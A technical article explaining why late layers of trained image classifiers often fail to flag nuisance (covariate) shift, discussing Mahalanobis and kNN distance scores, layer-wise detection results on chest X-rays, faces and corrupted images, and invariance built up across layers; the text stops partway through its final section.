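# Why the late layers of trained classifiers miss nuisance shift: invariance, information bottlenecks and neural collapse

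## Nuisance shift, network layers and distance scores

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Its answers are unreliable on inputs that differ from those examples, and such inputs turn up as soon as the network goes into use. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection tries to identify the latter, usually by comparing the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data. Researchers in this field often report that the last layers of a classifier respond weakly when an input has changed in a way unrelated to its class, such as through added noise, blur or a different camera. How far that is true, and why it might happen, depends on the kind of change, the layer examined and the measure of how unusual an input is.

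### A new scanner and an unseen disease

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own chest X-rays to tell lung opacity (a hazy patch in the lung) from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The hospital then buys a new X-ray machine. The new films have a different contrast and a finer grain, but a radiologist would give each patient the same label as before. Contrast and grain are nuisances here: properties of the input that carry no information about the label. A change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct labels unchanged is a nuisance shift. Most papers call it covariate shift. In symbols, with $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the label, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines it by two conditions:

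$$P^{\text{train}}(X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P^{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P^{\text{test}}(Y \mid X).$$

Some weeks later a patient arrives with a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it. The classifier has no such class, so either of its two answers is wrong. This is a semantic shift, the arrival of inputs from classes absent in training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a change in $P(Y)$ and points out that this also changes $P(X)$, because new classes come with new images. A detector that only detects that inputs look different therefore cannot distinguish semantic shift from nuisance shift.

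Both events are common in medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test how well pneumonia classifiers generalize from one hospital system to another. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* covers COVID-19 X-rays taken on several models of device. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) classes changes in imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group as covariate shift, and a new disease as semantic shift. It adds a category for inputs of the wrong kind, such as a CT slice fed to an X-ray classifier.

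Deciding which shifts count as nuisance takes some judgement. Hong and colleagues class children's X-rays as covariate shift for a classifier trained on adults, as does *MaRS* (2026), which proposes a distance-based detector. But a child's chest differs from an adult's in anatomy as well as in appearance on film, and it is debatable whether all of these differences are irrelevant to the diagnosis. The decision also depends on the task, since the background of a photograph is a nuisance for a network that names objects but is what a network that names scenes has to learn.

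Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag nuisance shift at all. Yang and colleagues note that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test generalisation, meaning whether the classifier still gets the answer right. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) requires a detector to accept covariate-shifted images of known classes as normal. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. One detector might flag a bicycle as an unknown category, while another flags that a system is now running at night, when the categories are familiar but accuracy will probably drop. If a detector should accept covariate-shifted images, a last layer that ignores a new scanner is working as it should, but that layer is a poor choice for a hospital that wants to know when its equipment has drifted outside what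 the classifier was built for.

### From image to feature vector

A deep network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes on the output of the one before. In a convolutional network, the usual design for the experiments described here, a layer produces $M$ grids of numbers called feature maps, each $D \times D$ in size. Each grid records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. To turn this into something one can measure distances on, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, average each grid over its positions:

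$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{1}{D^2}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} h_{ij}(\mathbf{x}).$$

The result is a list of $M$ numbers, the layer's feature vector for the image $\mathbf{x}$. Averaging discards where a pattern occurred and dilutes anything small. For example, a grey patch covering a twentieth of the grid has a twentieth of the weight in the average.

The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer, just before the output. In ResNet-18, a small standard network that recurs throughout this literature, its feature vector $f(\mathbf{x})$ has 512 entries. The final step is linear. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and the network turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

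$$P(y = c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_c^\top f(\mathbf{x}) + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\mathbf{w}_{c'}^\top f(\mathbf{x}) + b_{c'})}.$$

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, this loss depends on the features only through $(\mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2)^\top f(\mathbf{x})$. So for the X-ray classifier, which has 512 feature dimensions, changing the features along any of the 511 directions orthogonal to $\mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2$ leaves the loss unchanged. With ten classes, at most nine directions affect the loss.

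Cross-entropy alone therefore neither rewards nor penalises whatever else the penultimate layer carries. Weight decay, which most training recipes also use, tends to remove it. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, so a weight persists only if the loss gradient keeps offsetting the shrinkage. Weights that feed only the 511 idle directions get no such gradient and should fade, while the features that separate the classes should remain. This is only a tendency, because many networks, including ResNet-18, rescale the output of each convolution, which cancels much of the effect of a weight's size, and because one weight can feed several directions. The limit of this tendency is called neural collapse, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) summarises as the features of each class collapsing to their class mean late in training.

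This reasoning applies only to training images. The loss does not directly constrain where the features of a film from an unfamiliar scanner land. They may land among the features of known films or far from them, in one of the idle directions that training left unconstrained.

### Measuring how far away an input lies

Most of the evidence about late layers comes from distance scores, which measure how far an input's feature vector lies from those of the training data. Two of these scores are the most widely used.

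Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score to this problem. They take a trained classifier, leave it as it is, and compute the mean feature vector $\hat{\boldsymbol\mu}_c$ of each class over the training set. They also compute one covariance matrix $\hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}$, shared by all classes, which records how the features of individual images scatter around their class means. The distance of a new input is then

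$$D(\mathbf{x}) = \min_c \,(f(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\boldsymbol\mu}_c)^\top \hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}^{-1} (f(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\boldsymbol\mu}_c),$$

that is, the distance to the nearest class. (Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front and call the result a confidence.) The inverse covariance does the important work. Imagine two uncorrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 2 within each class and the other with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the new scanner moves both by 0.5, the first adds $(0.5/2)^2 \approx 0.06$ to the distance and the second adds $(0.5/0.1)^2 = 25$. A small movement in a direction where training images barely vary counts for a great deal, and the same movement in a direction where they vary freely almost disappears.

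Lee and colleagues justify the formula by noting that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share one covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form above. The converse does not hold, since a softmax classifier can also use features that are far from Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class for normality and rejected the Gaussian assumption at the 0.05 level.

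Their own score, the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance, needs no such assumption. They divide the penultimate feature vector by its length, $\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{x})/\lVert f(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2$, do the same for every training image, and take the distance from the new vector to its $k$-th closest training vector:

$$r_k(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

They used $k = 50$ for a ten-class dataset and $k = 200$ for a hundred-class one. Because each feature vector is divided by its length, the kNN score does not change when a nuisance shift, such as a new scanner, changes only the lengths of the vectors and not their directions.

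Choosing a threshold turns a score into a detector, and two numbers summarize how good the detector is. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked shifted input scores as more unusual than a randomly picked normal one. It needs no threshold, and it equals 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. FPR95 is the share of shifted inputs that pass as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

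AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers. The plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 93.92%, which makes the problem look nearly solved. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it caught 54.51% of the house numbers, so its FPR95 was about 45%.

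Nor do the two distance scores agree with each other. On one ResNet-18 that Sun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and weight decay, they report these values of FPR95:

| Shifted test set | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.24 | 27.97 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.73 | 18.50 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.50 | 47.84 |

Mahalanobis distance is three times better on house numbers and nearly four times worse on one of the scene datasets. When a paper reports that a layer misses a shift, the cause may therefore be the score rather than the layer.

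A linear probe avoids part of this problem. The experimenter freezes the network, collects a layer's feature vectors for a set of labelled images, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label, in our example whether a film came from the old scanner or the new one. If the probe succeeds on fresh images, the information is in the layer. The probe learns from labelled examples of the shift, whereas any distance score uses only normal data. The probe can therefore detect a shift that the distance score misses, for instance when changing the scanner moves the features in a direction where ordinary films already vary a lot. A probe failure is stronger evidence of lost information than a distance score failure, although a more flexible classifier might still find what a linear probe misses.

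### Why researchers look at several depths

Lee and colleagues expected layers before the penultimate one to hold more information specific to the individual input, so they computed separate class means and a covariance after each block of the network and scored every test image at each depth. The early scores often separated the foreign images better than the final score did, for example on LSUN. They then combined the scores in a weighted sum, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(\mathbf{x})$, where $M_\ell$ is the confidence at layer $\ell$. In the house-number experiment, this change alone raised the share of foreign images caught from 54.51% to 91.45%.

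The gain is large, but the weights $\alpha_\ell$ came from a small classifier fitted using 1,000 validation images from the foreign set. When Lee and colleagues tuned on artificially perturbed training images instead, the results held up in many cases but fell sharply in some. A more serious limit for the question of nuisance shift is that the foreign images came from entirely different datasets. House numbers differ from photographs of animals in class, colour, texture and framing, so the result doesn't show which of these differences the early layers detected.

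A simple account of depth is nevertheless widely accepted, in which early layers react to changed pixel statistics and late layers react to new classes. In the hospital example, an early layer should flag the new scanner and the penultimate layer should flag the pneumothorax. Ray writes that the second stage of a ResNet "is known to capture texture and domain shifts", while the fourth and last stage captures semantic content, and combines the two in a detector. His example of a domain shift is again SVHN, although its digits are also classes that CIFAR-10 lacks.

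Other papers make looser versions of this claim. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) assigns textures and edges to low-level features and concepts to high-level ones, but it allows that the kind of nuisance matters, since blur mostly disturbs the low-level features while elastic distortion of the image impairs the higher ones. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats statistics from shallow layers as pure style and features from the top of the network as a mixture of style and meaning. If the top layer holds a mixture, the scanner should still leave some trace there, whereas the strict version predicts almost none. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasoning behind the strict version, which is that a detector that uses only one representation will miss a shift when the model is invariant to the features responsible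 for it. The paper offers this as motivation, and whether trained classifiers are that invariant has to be measured.

Published results on whether late layers miss nuisance shift are mixed. When Anthony and Kamnitsas tried to detect pacemakers that their X-ray classifier had never seen, they got an AUROC of 57.1 at the last hidden layer and 75.1 at the best layer. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) found that a multi-layer Mahalanobis score was nearly perfect on medical images with both semantic and nuisance shift, and much worse where only the cell type was new. In contrast, *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that modern detectors, many of which use only the end of the network, are highly sensitive to covariate shift. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that classifiers trained on intermediate layers often kept their accuracy under shift better than those trained on the penultimate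 layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that depth steadily removes nuisances.

A fair test of whether late layers miss nuisance shift has to keep the classes fixed, change one nuisance at a time, and compare layers with the same score. Some standard test sets allow this. ImageNet-C, for instance, applies corruptions such as noise and blur to photographs of known classes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists it under covariate shift, separately from the sets it uses for semantic shift, such as iNaturalist.

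## Three ways a late layer can miss a shift, and how often it does

Suppose the hospital's detector uses the penultimate layer, and the films from the new scanner get ordinary distance scores. There are at least three possible reasons the detector missed the shift. The features may not have moved at all. They may have moved in a direction that the score gives little weight. Or they may have moved a long way and landed among the features of ordinary films. The AUROC is low in every case, so the hospital cannot tell from it alone what to repair.

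### No movement, discounted movement and overlap

Let $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ be films of the same patient from the old and new scanners, and let $\boldsymbol\delta = f(\mathbf{x}') - f(\mathbf{x})$ be the change in the penultimate features. If the features do not move, $\boldsymbol\delta = \mathbf{0}$ and the layer is invariant to the change of scanner. No distance score or linear probe on this layer can then separate the two films, and neither can the classifier's output. The hospital would have to use an earlier layer to detect the change.

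Discounted movement is harder to picture, because it depends on the score. Let $\mathbf{u} = f(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\boldsymbol\mu}_c$ be the position of the old film relative to its class mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the new film from that mean is

$$(\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol\delta)^\top \hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}^{-1} (\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol\delta) = \mathbf{u}^\top \hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{u} + 2\,\mathbf{u}^\top \hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta + \boldsymbol\delta^\top \hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta.$$

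If the scanner moves every film by the same $\boldsymbol\delta$, the middle term averages to zero over the class, and the mean distance rises by the last term. How well the score detects the shift depends on the size of this rise relative to the variation among normal films. With 512 Gaussian features, the distance of normal films follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. A scanner that moves every film by three within-class standard deviations along one direction raises the mean by only 9, for an AUROC of about 58%. A linear probe trained on films from both scanners would use just that direction, and its AUROC would be about 98% if the classes do not differ along it. Real features are not Gaussian, so these figures are a rough guide. But the Mahalanobis score always sums over all directions, so variation in the others can hide a large change in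 one. The kNN score instead discounts changes in the length of the feature vector.

In an overlap, the features move, possibly a long way, but end up near those of ordinary training data. If the new scanner shifts the features of pleural effusion films into the cluster for lung opacity, the classifier misdiagnoses the films, but their distances are ordinary because only the nearest class counts.

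If a linear probe can separate old films from new ones, the layer's features must have moved. Overlap is harder to diagnose, because a probe may do only moderately well when the two kinds of film share a region. Sometimes the shift is detectable only in a batch of films. If 5% of the old scanner's films lie close to the boundary between the classes and 40% of the new scanner's do, one film near the boundary is weak evidence of a shift, but a week's worth of films would make it obvious.

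### Lost accuracy means moved features

Unmoved features cannot fully explain why a late layer misses a severe shift. The classifier's answer depends on the image only through the penultimate features, so identical features give identical answers. If accuracy falls from 95% on clean images to 70% on corrupted copies of the same images, the features of at least a quarter of the images have moved along directions that separate the classes.

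Accuracy drops of this size are common. CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, and *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* tested networks on it at the highest severity. The best of them, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), averaged 71% accuracy even after a search for its best layer. Standard networks classify well over 90% of the clean images correctly.

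Overlap between classes accounts for part of this loss. In the same paper, Uselis and Oh froze a ResNet-18 and trained a new linear classifier on the penultimate features of the corrupted images, with correct labels. This classifier reached 70.3% accuracy, and a small nonlinear network in its place reached 71.0%. If corruption had only shifted each class as a whole, the new classifier should have recovered most of the lost accuracy, so features from different classes must overlap.

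Uselis and Oh also measured the movement directly. They took each feature in a layer, made one histogram of its values on clean images and one on corrupted images, and computed the total variation distance between the two,

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v} |P(v) - Q(v)|,$$

which is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that do not overlap. Averaged over the features of a layer, the distance was generally larger at the last layer than at the intermediate ones. Layers with larger distances also gave lower accuracy.

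*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* gives further evidence, from an experiment on telling photographs of ImageNet's classes apart from photographs of other things. A Mahalanobis score at the penultimate layer of a RegNet (another convolutional network) had an average AUROC of 80.57 on clean photographs. When both sets were given the same corruption, the average fell to 26.25, far worse than guessing. A corrupted photograph of a familiar class usually scored as more unusual than an equally corrupted photograph of an unfamiliar one. The corruption must have moved the penultimate features, because otherwise the AUROC would have stayed at 80.57.

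If a shift leaves accuracy intact, accuracy can't show whether the features moved. For example, a new scanner with slightly different contrast may change no diagnoses. It is still possible that mild nuisance shifts don't move the features at all.

### Nuisances that varied in training and nuisances that did not

Most training recipes crop each photograph at a random place, flip it left to right, and often change its colours, while keeping the label the same. The network receives a different version of the image in each pass through the data, and the loss is low only if it classifies all the versions correctly. Training therefore directly rewards class scores that do not depend on the crop or the colour, but the features can still differ in directions that the final linear layer ignores.

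A dead column of detector elements in a failing sensor puts the same bright line through every film. If no training film had such a line, the loss never pushed the network to ignore it or to respond to it. The line's effect on the penultimate features then depends on filters that the network learned for other purposes. Those filters may let the line through or suppress it, and the line may even resemble something diagnostic, such as the edge of a collapsed lung.

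By this distinction, many of the nuisances that a classifier is most reliably invariant to are not shifts. A photograph cropped the way the training photographs were is in-distribution, and a detector should accept it. The dispute is about nuisances outside the training range. Hong and colleagues trace several of these, such as blur, poor contrast and overexposure, to incorrect operation or poor equipment.

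The line between the two groups is not sharp. Training with random contrast changes may also make a network less responsive to a contrast that was not in the training data. In that case, the same training that makes a classifier robust to a new scanner also makes the scanner harder to detect. Frequency in the training data matters too. A combination of properties that appears in one training image in a hundred has varied in training, but training has put little pressure on the network to handle it well.

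### Chest X-rays with an added object

Anthony and Kamnitsas changed one nuisance while keeping the classes fixed. They trained a ResNet18 on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, to distinguish an enlarged heart from a pneumothorax, and held back a tenth of the films. In each held-back film, they pasted a grey square at a random position, covering 5, 7.5 or 10% of the image. They computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network, such as a convolution or normalisation, using the class means and covariances of the training films' features at that point. The normal and shifted sets contain the same films, so any difference in score comes from the square.

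Larger squares were easier to detect, and earlier layers detected squares better than the last hidden layer, where the AUROC was poor. The AUROC for a white ring peaked at a different depth than for a square. When Anthony and Kamnitsas fitted the weights for summing layer scores to one artefact, detection of the other got worse.

The AUROC also tended to rise after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A ReLU's output is a function of its input, so it cannot add information to the feature maps. The gain must come from the next steps, which average each map over its positions and compute the distance. Changes in AUROC from one layer to the next therefore do not reliably show how much information about the artefact each layer contains.

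For more realistic shifts, they trained networks to detect pleural effusion on films without medical devices and tested them on films with pacemakers. In a separate experiment they trained only on men and tested on women. They used ResNet18 and VGG16, an older convolutional design without ResNet's shortcut connections, and averaged over five splits of the data. These are the AUROC values:

| Shift | Network | Last hidden layer | Best single point | Sum of all layers | Sum without last hidden layer |
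|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | ResNet18 | 57.1 | 75.1 (module 51) | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| Pacemaker | VGG16 | 55.8 | 76.4 (module 40) | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| Women | ResNet18 | 55.6 | 72.2 (module 44) | 64.3 | 70.3 |
| Women | VGG16 | 55.2 | 76.3 (module 43) | 63.0 | 66.7 |

In every row, the last hidden layer scores 17 to 21 points below the best point in the network. Part of this gap comes from selection, because Anthony and Kamnitsas found the best point by testing dozens of them on the shifted films. They label these results an oracle, since a hospital could not run such tests for a shift it has not yet encountered. The sums are a fairer comparison because they weight all layers equally. Leaving out the last hidden layer improved the sum in all four rows, by 1.4 to 6.9 points.

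Detection works best at points late in the network. When Anthony and Kamnitsas divided each network into four stretches and combined the scores within each stretch, the deepest stretch was the best for pacemakers in both networks, with AUROCs of 76.1 and 75.0. For women, the best stretch was the deepest in VGG16 and the third of four in ResNet18. So for these shifts, detection gets worse only near the very end of the network.

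The reason it comes there is less clear. The maximum softmax probability, a simple confidence measure, was hardly better than the last hidden layer, with 58.4 for pacemakers and 57.0 for women on ResNet18. ODIN, a confidence score that also perturbs the input slightly, did better, with 66.1 and 60.4 on ResNet18 and 70.3 and 64.4 on VGG16, although Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned its settings on shifted films. The shifts therefore had some effect on the classifier's response, but the low softmax figures make it unlikely that most of the shifted films collected near the boundary between the two classes. The films could have landed inside the normal clusters, moved in directions that the Mahalanobis score discounts, or hardly moved. A linear probe on the last hidden layer, trained to separate films with and without pacemakers, would help to decide between these explanations, but the experiments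 do not include one.

Both shifts are also imperfect examples of nuisance. Pacemaker patients have heart disease, and heart failure is a common cause of pleural effusion, so a pacemaker carries some information about the label. Women's films differ from men's in anatomy. The grey square is the cleanest example in the set, and the last hidden layer did badly on it too.

### Age, brightness and time

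The best documented example of overlap is in face photographs. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, trained a ResNet18 to tell men from women using only faces of 26-year-olds, and tested it on younger and younger people. The Mahalanobis score at the penultimate layer had an AUROC between about 48 and 60 for every age group. For one-year-olds its AUROC was 51.2, compared with 80.7 for the maximum softmax probability and 90.7 for ODIN.

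The features had certainly moved, because the classifier's confidence is computed from them and it had changed. A projection onto the main directions of variation showed the younger faces drifting into the space between the male and female clusters, though most still overlapped the clusters. If the class means are six within-class standard deviations apart, a face exactly halfway is three from each, which adds only 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, as negligible here as in the scanner example. The Mahalanobis score therefore misses some of these faces because they overlap the clusters and others because it gives their movement little weight. A confidence score does better because it measures position along the direction that separates the two classes, which is the one that matters here.

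Park and colleagues found further support by changing the training loss. They added terms that push the class means apart and spread the features over more dimensions. The Mahalanobis AUROC for one-year-olds rose from 51.2 to 90.3, while accuracy on 26-year-olds barely changed. When the clusters are farther apart, a face between them lies far from both. However, age is not a pure nuisance in this task. A baby's face shows its sex much less clearly than an adult's, so a good classifier ought to put it between the clusters.

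The same paper has a counterexample to the idea that penultimate layers miss nuisance shift. Park and colleagues trained another ResNet18 to predict a child's sex from an X-ray of the hand, using unmodified films only, and then multiplied the brightness of test films by a range of factors. This imitates a badly configured machine. The network had seen no brightness variation beyond whatever the original films contained. At the penultimate layer, the Mahalanobis AUROC was as follows:

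| Brightness factor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 93.7 | 64.5 | 53.3 | 58.5 | 69.0 | 85.8 | 91.9 |

This layer makes it easy to detect a strong change in a nuisance that did not vary during training, but a weak change is almost invisible. If a machine failed gradually, the detector would miss the early part of the failure. If the network had been trained on films with random brightness changes, the penultimate layer would probably have responded less at every factor, though the experiment did not test this.

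A third pattern appeared in text, when Park and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify book reviews from 2005 as positive or negative and tested it on later years. By 2014 the AUROC had risen to 76.8 for Mahalanobis distance but fallen to 38.9 for maximum softmax probability, because the network was more confident on the new reviews than on the old ones. The later reviews had moved away from both the training data and the decision boundary, so a detector based on confidence would have treated them as especially normal.

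### Rare groups and the penultimate layer

If late layers tended to be invariant, they should respond less than intermediate layers when a test image differs from the training images in some nuisance. Uselis and Oh tested this on photographs of faces and found the opposite for groups that were rare in training. Their sensitivity score compares the training and test images of one group $g$, such as blond men, at layer $l$:

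$$\text{sens}_l = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{dist}_l(\mathcal{D}_{\text{train},g},\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{test},g})}{\text{dist}_l(\mathcal{D}_{\text{train},g},\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train},g})}\right|,$$

where $\text{dist}_l$ is the mean squared distance between the features of all pairs of images, one from each set. A score of 0 means that the test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from each other. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the network sorts by hair colour, and on a variant of it, intermediate layers had low scores for all groups. The penultimate layer had much higher scores for the rare groups and showed less separation for the common ones. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* reads this as evidence that intermediate layers are more invariant than the penultimate layer.

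The formula leaves room for another reading. A mean squared distance between two sets splits into the spread of each set and the squared distance between their centres. If $V_{\text{train}}$ and $V_{\text{test}}$ are the total variances of the two sets and $\Delta$ is the distance between their centres, the score becomes

$$\text{sens}_l = \frac{\left|\,V_{\text{test}} - V_{\text{train}} + \Delta^2\,\right|}{2\,V_{\text{train}}}.$$

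The score depends heavily on its denominator. If the centres are one unit apart, the score is 0.1 when both sets have a variance of 5 and 1 when both have a variance of 0.5. Features of training images bunch together towards the end of a classifier, so the score can rise at the penultimate layer even if the test images move no further than before. It can also rise when the network has memorised the few training examples of a rare group, because new members of that group will then land elsewhere. That rise would reflect a failure to generalise, whether or not a nuisance had changed.

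Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with a layer that removes all variation except the class, and it seems to contradict the poor detection results of Anthony and Kamnitsas. Overlap explains much of the contradiction. The sensitivity score compares a blond man with other blond men, whereas a distance detector compares him with the nearest class of any kind. The standard CelebA network classified only 46.9% of its worst group correctly, presumably the blond men, who are the smallest group. It therefore placed more than half of that group's test images among the faces without blond hair. These images are far from the training images of their own group, so their sensitivity score is high, but they are close to normal data, so their distance score is ordinary.

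The paper's main results concern a related question, which is how well a linear probe trained at each layer can still predict the correct class under shift. The probes here learn class labels and not the presence of the shift. With plenty of labelled shifted images for training the probes, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the penultimate layer by these margins, in percentage points:

| Test set | ResNet | Vision transformer |
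|---|---|---|
| CMNIST (coloured digits) | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| MultiCelebA | +6.3 | not reported |

On CIFAR-100-C the differences were small, +1.6 and −0.2. The most striking figure comes from CMNIST, where the shift is not a nuisance shift. The network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5, and in the training images the digit's colour predicts the answer better than its shape does, so training favoured keeping colour and discarding some of the shape. In the test images colour no longer predicts anything. CIFAR-10-C is a fairer test of nuisance shift, and there the gain is real for the ResNet but close to zero for the transformer. The comparison reports the best of several layers, chosen by accuracy on the shifted images, so gains of one or two points may only reflect that choice.

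Uselis and Oh checked whether the larger size of the earlier layers explains the ResNet's gain. Layer 6 has 4,096 features and the penultimate layer has 512. After reducing every layer to 512 dimensions, the probe at layer 6 still reached 74.6% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 69.9% at the penultimate layer.

Accuracy can depend heavily on the classifier fitted to a layer's features. In Waterbirds, a set of photographs, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A probe trained on the original unbalanced images reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy on the penultimate layer and 86.7% on the layer before it. When the probe was trained on images with all combinations of bird and background equally represented, the two layers reached 93.9% and 94.0%. The penultimate features still contained the information needed to recognise the bird, but the probe trained on unbalanced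 data had used the background instead. Anyone looking only at the network's final predictions would have attributed this loss to the features.

### Which layers each corruption disturbs

Sensor noise can disturb late layers more than early ones, which is not what we would expect if early layers respond to pixel statistics and late layers to meaning. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applied the same corruption to images from CIFAR-100, which supplied the known classes, and to images from other datasets, then measured how well each block of a network still separated the two. Gaussian noise reduced separation most in the deep layers, while defocus blur reduced it in the early ones. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of textures, all the noise-type corruptions harmed the deeper layers more, while motion blur and brightness changes harmed the earlier layers more and left the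 later ones relatively informative.

These results measure how corruption interferes with the detection of new classes. A detector built to flag the noise itself might do so easily in the early layers, where noise changes nearly every value, even though those layers still separate the classes. The experiment does show that noise reaches the deep layers and disrupts them, so "no movement" is unlikely to describe a late layer under noise. The CIFAR-100 network's deep layers were disrupted even though it was trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image to make a network more robust. A network trained without AugMix may show a different order.

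Combining the blocks gave more stable results than using any single one. Across the fifteen corruptions, the AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.26 for the best single block and 0.17 for the combined score. Anthony and Kamnitsas reached a similar conclusion using separate detectors at four depths. On films with pacemakers and films of women together, four detectors with their own thresholds reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of normal and shifted films classified correctly) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They had tuned the thresholds on the same two shifts, so 71.4% is an upper limit on what a hospital could expect.

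### What depth and type of shift determine

The most consistent finding is that no single layer is best for every shift. Anthony and Kamnitsas found this with artefacts on identical films, the 2026 corruption experiments showed it with noise and blur, and the best layer for the probes also changed from one dataset to another. The last hidden layer is a particularly poor default for small added objects and unfamiliar patient groups, where a slightly earlier point in the network did much better.

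There is much weaker support for a rule that early layers detect pixel-level changes and late layers detect changes of meaning. Grey squares fit the rule, since they were easier to detect in early layers. Brightness does not, since the penultimate layer detected it well once the change was large. Pacemakers do not fit either, since the deepest part of the network detected them best and only its final output failed. Counting a pacemaker as a change of meaning, because it is a recognisable object, does not save the rule, since the penultimate layer should then detect it, and the AUROC there was 57.1.

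There is no general percentage for how often late layers miss nuisance shift. With a distance score on the penultimate layer, published tests include clear misses (pacemakers, unseen sex, younger faces), a clear success (strong changes in brightness) and intermediate results (book reviews). Researchers chose these shifts for various reasons, and the shifts do not represent those that occur in deployment. Most of the networks are also small, and in several comparisons the vision transformer lost much less detection performance between its best layer and its last than the ResNet did. The ResNet's loss may be partly due to the tunnel effect, in which later layers compress what earlier ones have already separated.

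Overlap is well documented, both in the younger faces and in the corrupted images that a retrained classifier could not sort. Discounted movement follows from how the score is calculated, and the younger faces illustrate it too. The case of no movement has the least direct support, since every experiment here that measured the features under a nuisance shift found that they moved. But the experiments provide the least evidence about mild changes that resemble the alterations used in training, such as a slightly different contrast, and complete invariance is most plausible for those changes.

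## Invariance built up layer by layer

One explanation for missed nuisance shifts is that each layer of any network removes a little of the variation in its input, and training makes the layers remove variation that does not help separate the classes. These reductions compound with depth, so a scanner with slightly different contrast would barely change the penultimate features. To explain why larger shifts are also missed, this account has to assume that a network also removes variation from nuisances that never varied in its training images.

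### What one layer can cancel

Let $T$ be a change to an image, such as shifting it one pixel to the right. A layer $f$ is invariant to $T$ if $f(T\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x})$. It is equivariant to $T$ if $f(T\mathbf{x}) = T' f(\mathbf{x})$, where $T'$ is a corresponding change to the features. An invariant layer erases the difference between the two images, while an equivariant layer keeps it in a predictable form that later layers can use.

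Convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so it is equivariant to shifts, meaning that the responses move with the image. It can also be invariant to other changes, such as a constant offset in brightness. A filter with weights $(-1, 0, 1)$ over three neighbouring pixels of brightness 10, 10 and 60 gives a response of 50. Adding 20 to every pixel leaves the response at 50, but multiplying every pixel by 1.4 raises it to 70. The same holds for any filter whose weights sum to zero: it removes a constant offset, but its response scales with the brightness. In the hand X-ray experiment, Park and colleagues multiplied the brightness, so filters of this kind would not have removed the change.

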